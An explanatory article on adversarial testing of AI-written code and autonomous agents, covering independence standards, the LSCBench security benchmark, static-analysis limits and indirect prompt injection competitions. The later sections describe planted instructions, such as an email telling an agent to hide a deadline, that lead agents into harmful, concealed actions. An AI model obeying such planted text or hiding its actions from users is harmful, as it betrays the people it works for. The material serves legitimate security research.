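# Independent adversarial testing of AI-written code and autonomous agents

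## What adversarial testing is and who does it

Adversarial testing means attacking a computer system, normally with its owner's permission, to find out how it can fail or do harm. Ordinary software testing, by contrast, checks that a program does its job. Security specialists have long done adversarial testing on software and networks, and they now also test AI-written programs and AI systems that act on a person's behalf.

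AI-written code is code that an AI system produced, even if a person edited it afterwards. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. A coding agent is an autonomous agent that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little human input. The difference between code and agents matters to a tester because a flaw in code does nothing until somebody triggers it, whereas an attacker can persuade an agent to take the harmful step itself.

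### A web framework built in a week

In February 2026 Faulkner, an engineering manager at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, used an AI model to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took under a week and cost about $1,100 in model fees. Faulkner defined each task, the model wrote both the code and its tests, and the change went in if the tests passed. AI agents reviewed the proposed changes, and other agents dealt with the review comments. Faulkner chose the architecture and regularly had to correct changes that looked right but were wrong. The result, called vinext, came with more than 1,700 small tests and 380 that drive a real browser. Cloudflare labelled it experimental, but a US government beta site, CIO.gov, was already running on it.

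Outsiders began attacking the code within days. Hacktron, a security company, ran its AI tester (an AI system that carries out the attacks) on it overnight. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports 45 flaws, 24 of which a researcher confirmed by hand. The worst let one visitor's request pick up another visitor's login when the two requests arrived at the same moment. The code's own tests could not have caught this flaw because they sent one request at a time.

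A second company, cubic, used its own AI reviewer to find a different flaw, described in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026). A login check worked during development but silently disappeared from the finished version of a site. Many of vinext's tests came from Next.js's own collection, but Cloudflare had picked them feature by feature and had not included the Next.js test closest to this failure. The security team at Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven flaws, two of them critical, according to PentesterLab (2026). Some of these overlapped with Hacktron's. Hacktron and cubic both sell the tools they used, which is a good reason to be skeptical of how they describe the flaws but a weaker reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since fixes followed.

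### Who could have attacked it first

The agent that wrote the code was the nearest candidate to test it, since it already had the source in view and could have tried attacks right away. But it still had whatever misunderstanding of the task caused the flaw. An agent that has overlooked simultaneous visitors is unlikely to write a test with two at once.

The next kind of tester is another AI model, or a fresh session of the same one. vinext used such reviewers to check proposed changes as they came in. Reviewing code this way makes it hard to spot conflicts between two parts that are each correct on their own. Hacktron found several such conflicts, in which one layer of the framework read a web address differently from the next, so a visitor could bypass the login check between them.

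Cloudflare's own security team would have seen the source code, the servers it runs on and the company's record of past incidents. Such institutional knowledge matters a lot in security work. Hacktron traced one serious flaw in vinext to the absence of an unwritten Next.js rule that keeps pages for logged-in users out of the shared response cache. But the people most likely to remember that rule worked at Vercel rather than Cloudflare.

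A hired firm's contract limits what it sees by setting the scope, a written list of what testers may attack, by which means and when. A team writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, described such a job on a consumer assistant, an autonomous agent for everyday tasks. The testers first settled which accounts they would use, which actions were off limits and when they would stop. Then, using only the chat window that every customer has, they took full control of the computing environment the agent ran in.

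Bounty hunters look for flaws under a company's public rules, which offer anyone payment for each valid report. Competition entrants try to win a prize by attacking a target the organisers have prepared. Both usually have access only to what the public can see. For vinext, that included the source code, so Hacktron could set up its own sites and demonstrate its attacks on them.

Testers can find flaws using only what is publicly visible, without being given the source code. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026, and its founder said that AI had written all of the code. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the site uninvited, browsing as ordinary users. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, within minutes they found a key in the site's public code that opened the whole database, including 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.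 Jamieson O'Reilly, another researcher who had found the same problem, told reporters that the site had become popular before anyone thought to check the database, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

Outside evaluators are the testers farthest from the author. They are organisations that test or review an AI developer's systems but are not part of the developer. Some are non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They concentrate on the most capable AI models and on agents built from them, so their field included the model that wrote vinext but not vinext itself. Their access depends largely on the terms they negotiate with each developer.

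### Three senses of independence

Distance from the author is a loose measure, and engineers who check software for spacecraft and submarines have needed a more exact one. They call their work independent verification and validation (IV&V). In NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, verification answers the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation answers "Are we building the right product?" The professional body IEEE (2005) divided independence into three parts in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012.

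Technical independence means that the testers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They also use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developer, they check it separately, in case a fault in it hides a fault in the software.

Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the testing. The testers choose what to examine, how and when. They report their findings to both groups at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

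Testing is financially independent when someone outside the development organisation controls its budget, so that a project that runs late cannot take money from it. IEEE (2025) has since issued a new edition of the standard. NASA's *SWE-141*, the handbook entry that explains which projects need such testing, keeps all three senses of independence and applies them to human spaceflight and to projects that cost more than $1 billion, among others.

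A tester can have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* gives an example from the Space Shuttle programme of the early 1990s. The safety office at Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme. But it lacked financial independence because the programme paid for part of its checking. Some of that tension remains in NASA's current rules. A central budget pays for most of the testing, but if that money runs out, a project that qualifies for testing must pay for its own or obtain a waiver.

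IEEE also graded five common arrangements. In the classical arrangement, a separate organisation has full independence of all three kinds. The modified form weakens managerial independence because the testers report to the main contractor, which also builds some or all of the system. Integrated testers work beside the developers and give up some technical independence for faster feedback. An internal team, drawn from the developer's own staff, has each kind of independence only conditionally. An embedded team has very little independence of any kind because it attends the developers' reviews and mainly checks that they followed procedure.

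vinext's reviewing agents sit close to the embedded end, since the project they were checking had set them up and decided what they would look at. Whether a second AI model has technical independence is harder to say. It took no part in writing the code. If it shares its training with the author, however, IEEE's worry about common tools applies to it with some force. A hired firm usually has technical independence and only part of the other two, because the developer pays the bill and agrees the scope.

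Vercel was independent of Cloudflare in all three senses, but it was also a competitor. Under the US government's catalogue of security controls, as given on STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, independent testers should have no actual or perceived conflict of interest over the target's development, operation or management. Read literally, a rival can meet that condition. This may matter less than it seems, because a rival has a motive to report too much, and anyone can check an exaggerated report by trying to repeat the attack. It is harder to check a tester with a motive to report too little, because there is no attack to repeat if the tester leaves it out.

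### Six activities that people call testing

When a developer describes a system as tested, it could have done any of several things, and they leave different evidence behind.

| Activity | Question it answers | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Does the software do what its specification requires? | A pass or fail on each case that somebody thought to write |
| Automated scanning | Does the code or running system match a known pattern of weakness? | A list of suspected flaws, some of them false alarms |
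| Penetration testing | Can a skilled attacker, within agreed limits, get past the security features? | A working route in, with the steps to repeat it |
| Red-teaming | Would the defences as a whole hold against a realistic adversary? | An account of how far the attackers got and who noticed |
| Bug bounty | What can anyone who cares to look find? | Separate reports, each about one flaw |
| Audit | Are the developer's claims true, and do its practices meet a standard? | A reasoned opinion with a stated degree of confidence |

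A penetration test differs from a scan partly in depth. One definition in the *penetration testing* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, says that most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one. The US control, as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8 Mappings*, says that penetration testing goes beyond automated scanning and is limited by factors such as time, resources and skills. A clean result therefore means that testers with a given level of skill found nothing in the time they had. AI testers make the distinction between scans and penetration tests less clear. Hacktron's ran unattended, as a scanner does, and reported flaws that arise only when several parts of a program interact, but a person still had to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

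"Red-teaming" has two meanings. In security it means a simulated attack on a whole organisation, including its ability to notice and respond. *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing* on myctrl.tools describes it as extending penetration testing in this way. In AI the word often has a narrower meaning, which is a person typing prompts to make a chatbot produce what it should refuse. An article on Mondaq describes that kind of testing as useful but nowhere near sufficient for an agent that can run commands and send email.

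One weakness of bounties, not shown in the table, is that nobody records what the hunters checked and found sound. A month with few reports could therefore mean that the product is secure or that the prize attracted few hunters.

Unlike the rest, an audit examines a claim, and often a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of leading AI developers as rigorous third-party checking of safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. These auditors may run tests, but they would also read governance records, interview staff and examine systems that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which means justified confidence in a claim and the evidence behind it. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

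### More code than people can read

All of this competes for expert time, and the volume of code has outgrown even the ordinary review that software teams do before accepting a change. The best figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the total number of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each roughly doubled.

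The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share that humans approved without comment stayed at around half.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. They also warn that such measures miss defects and incidents. A flaw like the one in vinext's login handling could stay in a product for a long time before anyone had reason to undo the change that introduced it. They treat their estimates of the gain in output as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company had many new projects and no cap on spending for AI tools. A survey by Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security testing, also suggests, on weaker evidence,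 that checks lag behind development. In *When AI writes the code, who validates its security?*, only 9% of developers said that vulnerability testing fully keeps pace with development, and 31% said they lack the time to review AI-generated code before it goes live.

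## How the security of AI-written code is measured

Counts of undone changes miss hidden flaws, so researchers more often measure security with a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks that every AI system attempts under the same conditions. Each task gives the system a chance to make a known security mistake, and the researchers check whether it did. Results vary greatly with the choice of tasks and the method of checking, so it helps to follow one benchmark from start to finish.

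*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LSCBench, which covers seven programming languages. The benchmark is worth following because it attacks the finished programs instead of only inspecting their code.

### From a real vulnerability to a graded task

Wu and colleagues started with 150 real vulnerabilities. They took 115 from public records, favouring those with large fixes in large projects. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. For each vulnerability, the team had the flawed project and a fix.

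They then deleted code around each flaw and asked an agent to write it again. They did this at three sizes, turning 150 vulnerabilities into 450 tasks. In the smallest task, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, typically about 94 lines. In the middle one, it rewrites whole source files. In the largest, it rebuilds a substantial part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines.

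The agent being tested works from a specification that describes what the missing code must do but never mentions security. An AI model, Qwen3.8-Max, drafted the specifications without access to the fixes, because a writer who has seen a fix tends to reveal it. A second agent and the five experts then compared each draft with the fix and removed anything that hinted at it or would force the agent being tested to repeat the flawed design.

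One task, for example, asks for a service that attaches storage to a server by running the system's "mount" command. The specification gives the command and its inputs but not how the program should run it. If the program passes the inputs as a list, the server treats them only as inputs. If it pastes them into one line of text for the system's command shell, a user can store a path that ends in a semicolon and a second command, and the server will run that command too. Four of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested wrote code that passed the inputs as a list.

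The agent works alone, without network access, and may build and test the project as it likes. When it stops, the grading system copies its files into a clean environment, builds the program and runs two sets of tests that the agent cannot see or change. The functional tests use the program normally. The security tests attack the running program and check for resulting harm, such as a file that should not exist.

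### Checking that a test detects behaviour

The public collection that supplied most of the vulnerabilities already had tests, but the experts found them unfit for grading. Many of these tests searched the source code for a keyword or an error message that appeared in the official fix. An agent could pass some of them by adding a comment without fixing the flaw. The experts rewrote the tests with an AI model's help. They accepted a new set only if the flawed program passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed program passed both.

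They also ran controls, which are attempts whose correct grade is known in advance. One control restores the official fix and must pass every test, which shows that the task is solvable. Another restores the flawed code and adds every line of the fix as a comment, so the program still has the flaw. If this control passes the security tests, the tests are only matching text and the task is useless.

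A third control is an empty submission, which must fail both sets of tests. In eight tasks, it passed the security tests because there was nothing to attack. In most of these tasks, the program could not start without the missing code. Wu and colleagues dropped the affected vulnerabilities.

Such checks matter because the same weakness appears elsewhere. In SALLM, an older benchmark, Wu and colleagues found a test that tries to delete a protected file and looks for the expected error message, but does not check whether the file is still there.

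### Working code and secure code

LSCBench gives each agent one attempt per task and reports three pass rates, each as a share of all 450 tasks. The functional rate counts tasks where the code passes every functional test, and the security rate counts tasks where it passes every security test. The joint rate counts tasks where the same code passes both sets of tests. It is the most useful of the three because a program that does nothing can be secure.

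| Model | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Works and is secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 25.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 19.3% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 18.2% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

The last column shows percentages of the 150 vulnerabilities. The best model avoided only 12% of them at all three sizes, so a secure answer to one task is weak evidence that the model will avoid that flaw again.

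The models differed in which tasks they got right. At least one of the six produced working, secure code for 198 tasks (44.0%), while all six did so for only 19. To reach 44%, a company that ran all six models would still have to work out which answer to each task was the secure one.

Agents' code did not become less secure when they had to write more of it. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap tends to follow the surrounding code and so reproduces the original flaw, while an agent that designs the whole module can choose its own checks.

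None of these figures is a rate for AI-written code in general. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Sonnet-5.5 on 48 other tasks. Without being asked for secure code, the agent wrote code that both worked and was secure 86.7% of the time. The models differ, but such a wide gap is probably due more to the tasks, because LSCBench was designed to favour difficult cases.

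Memorized code may also lower the LSCBench scores. When the experts examined 120 failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a public project's original code, including its flaw. An agent writing new software has no flawed original to reproduce. The more common concern is that models will learn a benchmark's answers and score too well. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to address the ageing of benchmarks by generating new tasks as needed. Its tasks measure a different skill, finding and repairing planted flaws, and the best agent succeeded on 28.33% of them.

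### The YAML import

One LSCBench task shows how code can pass every functional test and still be dangerous. It involves a program that stores settings for other software and can export them as an archive of files in YAML, a common text format for settings, and import them later. The agent has to rewrite the import and export code, which has been removed. According to the specification, each file in an uploaded archive "is parsed as YAML into a mapping", meaning a list of names and values.

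In its default mode, the Java library that reads YAML here also creates an object of any Java class named by a tag in the file. Creating an object of some classes has immediate effects, such as opening a new file for writing. Anyone who can upload an archive can therefore make the server act on their behalf. Security specialists call this flaw unsafe deserialisation.

Kimi-K3 read eleven files for context and wrote a 207-line class that used the default mode. Its work was otherwise careful. During testing, it found that the program reported success after importing a corrupt archive, so it fixed the bug and expanded its own test from 27 checks to 33. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests.

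Kimi-K3's code failed all four security tests. Three uploaded archives whose tags created a file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an address the testers controlled. Kimi-K3 had tested its code with normal archives and a damaged one, but never a malicious one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol avoided the flaw by choosing the library's safe mode, which rejects such tags. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted code that did not compile.

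### Which flaws agents avoid

Wu and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities into eight families. The rates below combine all six models.

| Family | Example of the flaw | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads past the end of a block of memory | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | A file name leads out of the permitted folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | The program runs a user's text as a command | 23.9% |
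| Deserialisation | Uploaded data creates objects on the server | 19.0% |
| Access control | One user opens another user's records | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts values it should refuse | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | An outsider makes the server fetch an address of their choice | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | A response includes private data | 0.7% |

Agents did best where the defence is part of writing the code well. For example, a careful programmer checks that a list isn't empty before reading the first item, even when not thinking about attackers. Agents did worst where the defence depends on a policy, such as who may see which data. The last two rows cover only 15 vulnerabilities in total, but every model scored close to zero on both.

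One of these cases comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models. The missing function fetches content from a web address, or from the server's own disk if the address points there. The official fix restricts file reads to the models folder. All six models left out that check, so an outsider could read the server's password file.

The specification required the agents to read the file but didn't identify which files were off limits, so a low score in these families reflects missing information as well as poor judgement. However, people who ask an agent for software rarely spell out such limits, and LSCBench is designed to measure what happens when they don't.

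A follow-up experiment partly separates the two. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for the code to be secure as well and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose by 21.5 points to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 gained 16.9 points and Qwen3.8-Max 15.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. The share of working code barely changed. So three of the four models could write considerably safer code than they did by default. But most tasks still ended in insecure code, and the two lowest-scoring families stayed near the bottom, presumably because a general reminder doesn't specify which data is private.

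### Static analysers, exploits and expert review

Building attacks for 150 vulnerabilities takes a lot of expert work, so many researchers instead use static analysers, which inspect source code without running it. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), the simpler ones, such as Semgrep, look for known patterns, while CodeQL also traces how data moves between functions. Static analysers take few resources to run and give the same answer every time. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) notes that they can also cover parts of a program that no test reaches. But pattern rules cannot detect a missing permission check, because there is no faulty line to match.

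*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human reviewers on 1,080 pieces of code written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The reviewers judged 61% of the pieces secure, while Semgrep rated 60% secure and CodeQL 80%. But Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on only 65% of individual pieces, and CodeQL on 61%. A tool that labelled every piece secure would also have agreed with them 61% of the time. Semgrep found about half of the vulnerable pieces and CodeQL about a third.

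The largest reported gap between static analysis and testing comes from *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (January 2026). They examined three methods for making AI models write safer code, and graded the output with both static analysers and tests that run the code. CodeQL rated 64.8% to 98.5% of the output secure, depending on the method, but only 3.0% to 13.3% passed tests for both function and security. They conclude that static analysers overstate security by a factor of 7 to 21.

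I would not rely on the exact ratio. Between 37% and 60% of the output did not run, and analysers find little to flag in code that does nothing. Much of the gap therefore comes from broken code, which is less common now, and the models were old even at the time. The share of code that passed both the tests and every analyser was also higher than the share that passed the tests, with or without the analysers, which should be impossible.

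The direction of the error is more believable, and one of the three methods, PromSec, shows how the error can grow. PromSec repairs code repeatedly until a static analyser stops reporting problems. It had the highest CodeQL rating, 98.5%, but also the most code that didn't run. A developer who tells an agent to keep working until the warnings disappear may also get code that scores well but doesn't run.

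*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) tested 654 Python samples in which two static analysers had found no flaws. Starting with code that had already passed avoided the problem of comparing secure code with broken code. An AI model looked for possible flaws, and an AI agent then tried to exploit each one. The agent fully or partly confirmed a flaw in 95 samples, or about one in seven. Many of the samples came from collections of deliberately insecure code, so the rate for ordinary software could be much lower. But the agent attacked only the flaws the model had flagged, so it may well have missed others.

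A successful attack is the strongest evidence that a flaw is real, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that code is secure. LSCBench tests for one known vulnerability per task, so some of the code it counts as secure probably has other flaws. Expert review is slow, and it has the same limit when reviewers look for one flaw at a time, as Firouzi and Ghafari's did. AI judges are faster and can apply criteria written in plain language, but *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes their verdicts as varying widely with the wording of the prompt.

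### How existing flaws spread

Benchmarks usually give each agent a fixed project, but real projects differ in how secure they already are. To measure the effect of this difference, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of other code in the project (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, November 2026).

In one experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications. When the project already contained insecure applications, the share of new ones that worked and were secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty project. When the existing applications were secure, the share rose by 4.4 points. The agents didn't need the existing code for the task, and nobody told them to look at it.

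The other experiment used real projects in C and C++, languages in which memory errors are common. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code that had once contained such an error. They then found similar code elsewhere in the project and either kept or removed its safety check. Across five models, the share of secure answers averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked its check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%.

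The 35.4 points are the difference between results with insecure and secure surrounding code. The same difference for the web applications was 7.8 points, so the effect was still much larger in C and C++, where agents had to study the existing code to do the task. However, Sun and colleagues used only 20 pairs of tasks and picked places where the project contained similar code to copy. They also counted an answer as working if it compiled, which is much easier than passing a set of functional tests.

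Asking agents to follow the project's style made the effect worse. Warning them about existing bugs or asking for secure code reduced it but did not eliminate it. Even with a security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in secure surroundings but only 68% of the time in insecure ones.

Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review insecure code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Yet the agents rarely mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and three of the other four models never did. A separate review step therefore looks promising, but Sun and colleagues requested reviews only of flawed code, so they did not measure how often the agents would raise a false alarm about sound code.

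### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark grades code as the agent leaves it, but a company may still review, scan or attack that code before release. The joint rate therefore describes the code before those checks. The rate for the code that reaches users also depends on how many flaws the checks catch.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmarks also typically examine AI-written code without comparing it with human code for the same task. The choice of tasks makes this worse, because some benchmarks are built from tasks that human programmers had already got wrong. SusVibes, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), consists of 200 such tasks. LSCBench likewise begins with vulnerabilities that the original developers let through, so those developers would score zero by construction. A fair comparison would give new programmers the same specifications and hidden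 tests, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

Studies of real projects can compare AI-written and human code more directly. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, collected 37,623 pull requests from public projects, most of them by five coding agents and about 4,000 by people. A search for suspicious patterns found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Developers reversed 11.5% of the merged human changes within 90 days. For the agents, this rate ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin.

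This is only partly reassuring, because the search covered flaws such as passwords left in the code and could not detect a missing permission check or a response that returns too much data. Those are among the flaws that agents most often fail to avoid in LSCBench. People also choose which jobs to give an agent, and those may be easier. The data end in July 2025, before any of the models in LSCBench.

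Another study, *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to human-written code. This does not show that people write less secure code than AI does, because human-written code could have a lower rate of flaws if it also made up more than 75% of the code.

### Who runs and pays for the studies

Many of the most widely quoted figures come from companies that sell security products. For the *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), a prominent example, Veracode gave AI models 80 short functions with a gap to fill and checked the results with its own static analyser. On average the models filled the gap securely 56% of the time, about the same as in earlier reports. Veracode announced the result in July under the headline *LLMs are getting smarter but not safer* (2026).

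The average combines very different results for the four weaknesses the tasks cover. Across all the models it has tested, Veracode reports pass rates of 87% and 83% for two of the weaknesses, and 15% and 12% for the other two. To avoid the two low-scoring weaknesses, a model needs to know whether a piece of text came from a user, which a single function often doesn't show. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from the design of the test. Veracode acknowledges two other main limits: it tested models on their own, not as agents, and it did not check whether the code worked.

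*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security company IOActive, raises more doubt about static analysis as a measure of security. Flood gave 27 AI systems 730 prompts and graded the code with automated detectors. The average score was 58.9%. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.9%. It seems more likely that the detectors miss important differences than that a much weaker model writes safer code.

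Checkmarx, which sells security tools, paid an outside research firm, The Weather Report, to rerun two existing benchmarks, one of them SusVibes, on four recent models. According to Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx initiated the study but the research firm controlled its design and conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked and that 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the security flaw. Checkmarx's own page gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code rather than of all answers.

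| Study | Who ran or paid for it | How it judged security | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | University and Alibaba researchers, with Alibaba's computing | Attacks on the running program | At best 25.1% works and is secure |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mostly university researchers | Tests derived from real security fixes | At best 10.5% works and is secure |
| Lagonsin, on The Weather Report's study | Checkmarx paid | Two existing benchmarks | 24% to 36% works and is secure |
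| Veracode | Veracode | Its own static analyser | 56% secure on average |
| Flood | IOActive | Automated static detectors | Average score of 58.9% |

The figure for Zhao and colleagues comes from *Is AI coding safe?*, in which Endor Labs, another security vendor, launches a public ranking based on SusVibes. The figure is for models from 2025, so the higher numbers in the Checkmarx study may partly reflect newer models.

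In the table, the vendors Veracode and IOActive report higher rates of secure code than the university researchers do, mainly because they use easier checks. The study that Checkmarx paid for reports a rate close to LSCBench's. The vendors' commercial interest is easier to see in their choice of subject and their headlines than in their figures. LSCBench also involves a commercial interest, since Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was then evaluated on them. The model's middling score suggests that this gave it no great advantage.

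The studies' results differ more on remedies. In the Checkmarx study, a general security reminder added only 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks, far less than most models gained in LSCBench. Asking the model to list likely attacks before writing the code and to review its security afterwards raised the share of working, secure answers to between 47% and 56%, but used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

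## How autonomous agents are attacked in tests

Unlike the finished programs that LSCBench attacks, an autonomous agent takes direction from what it reads as well as from its code. Strangers write much of what it reads, including emails and web pages. The agent also holds the passwords and access tokens for its user's accounts, and it can often use them without asking first. An attacker may therefore be able to misuse those accounts by writing a message that the agent will read and obey, without exploiting a flaw in any code.

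Attackers can manipulate an agent through the material it reads because of how AI models receive input, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. An agent combines its developer's trusted instructions with the emails, files or pages it needs for the task, and the model gets all of this as a single input. If an email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the user. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. The broader and more common term is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's own chat window.

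### From planted text to unwanted action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a marketing email from the attacker, with instructions telling the agent to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

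The attacker only had to send an email. The agent already had permission to manage the inbox, so a system that monitors for unauthorised logins would not detect the attack.

Attackers can plant text wherever an agent will come across it. A coding agent may find it in a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description, and respond by adding a backdoor (a hidden way in) to the software. A computer-use agent, which works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, may find it in an advert beside the page it is using.

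### How a test decides that the attack succeeded

Researchers test for this by building a simulated workplace and giving the agent two conflicting tasks, a legitimate one from the user and a malicious one in the planted text. CAISI used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, team chat and banking. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

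Dziemian and colleagues added a second condition, that the attack stay hidden from the user. Most users read only an agent's final reply. The agent's actions are usually logged, but the log is too long and complicated for most people to check. Users who see signs of an attack in the reply have a chance to undo the damage, but otherwise the attack may go unnoticed for a long time.

They therefore judged most attacks twice. A program first compared the agent's actions with the harmful action the attacker wanted. An AI model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the attack. The reply had to score above 7 on each criterion for the attack to succeed. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the first and two used only the second.

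This condition lowers the published rates considerably. About 16% of attempts made Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts that led to the harmful action passed the second check. Its published rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. It usually left some sign of the action in its reply.

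### Two public competitions

The largest sets of results come from competitions run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which anyone could attack agents for prize money. The first took place in March and April 2025, and its organisers describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a second competition.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
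|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Did the attack have to stay hidden? | No | Yes, in most scenarios |

In 2025, attackers got every model to break its rules in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%, which helps explain why the second competition covered only indirect attacks.

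A little over 3% of attempts succeeded in both competitions, but the 2026 attackers had a harder job, so agents may still have improved. The organisers' own figures are not comparable either. The 2025 report's overall rate of 12.7% is a share of user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. The 2026 rate would rise to 12.8% if it counted only the attacks that participants submitted for judging and left out their trial runs.

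The 2026 attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call software tools (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). More capable models did only slightly better on average, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The developer mattered more than the model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly equal scores on a hard science exam, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often.

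Unlike real attackers, participants saw the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems right given how much participants knew, but less so given how much effort they could put in. The main rounds lasted two weeks, the prizes came to $40,000, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. A well-funded attacker who spent several months on one target might do better.

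Several companies whose models competed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, also helped design the scenarios, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. However, participants saw the models only under random names, and the models from Amazon and Meta did not do especially well.

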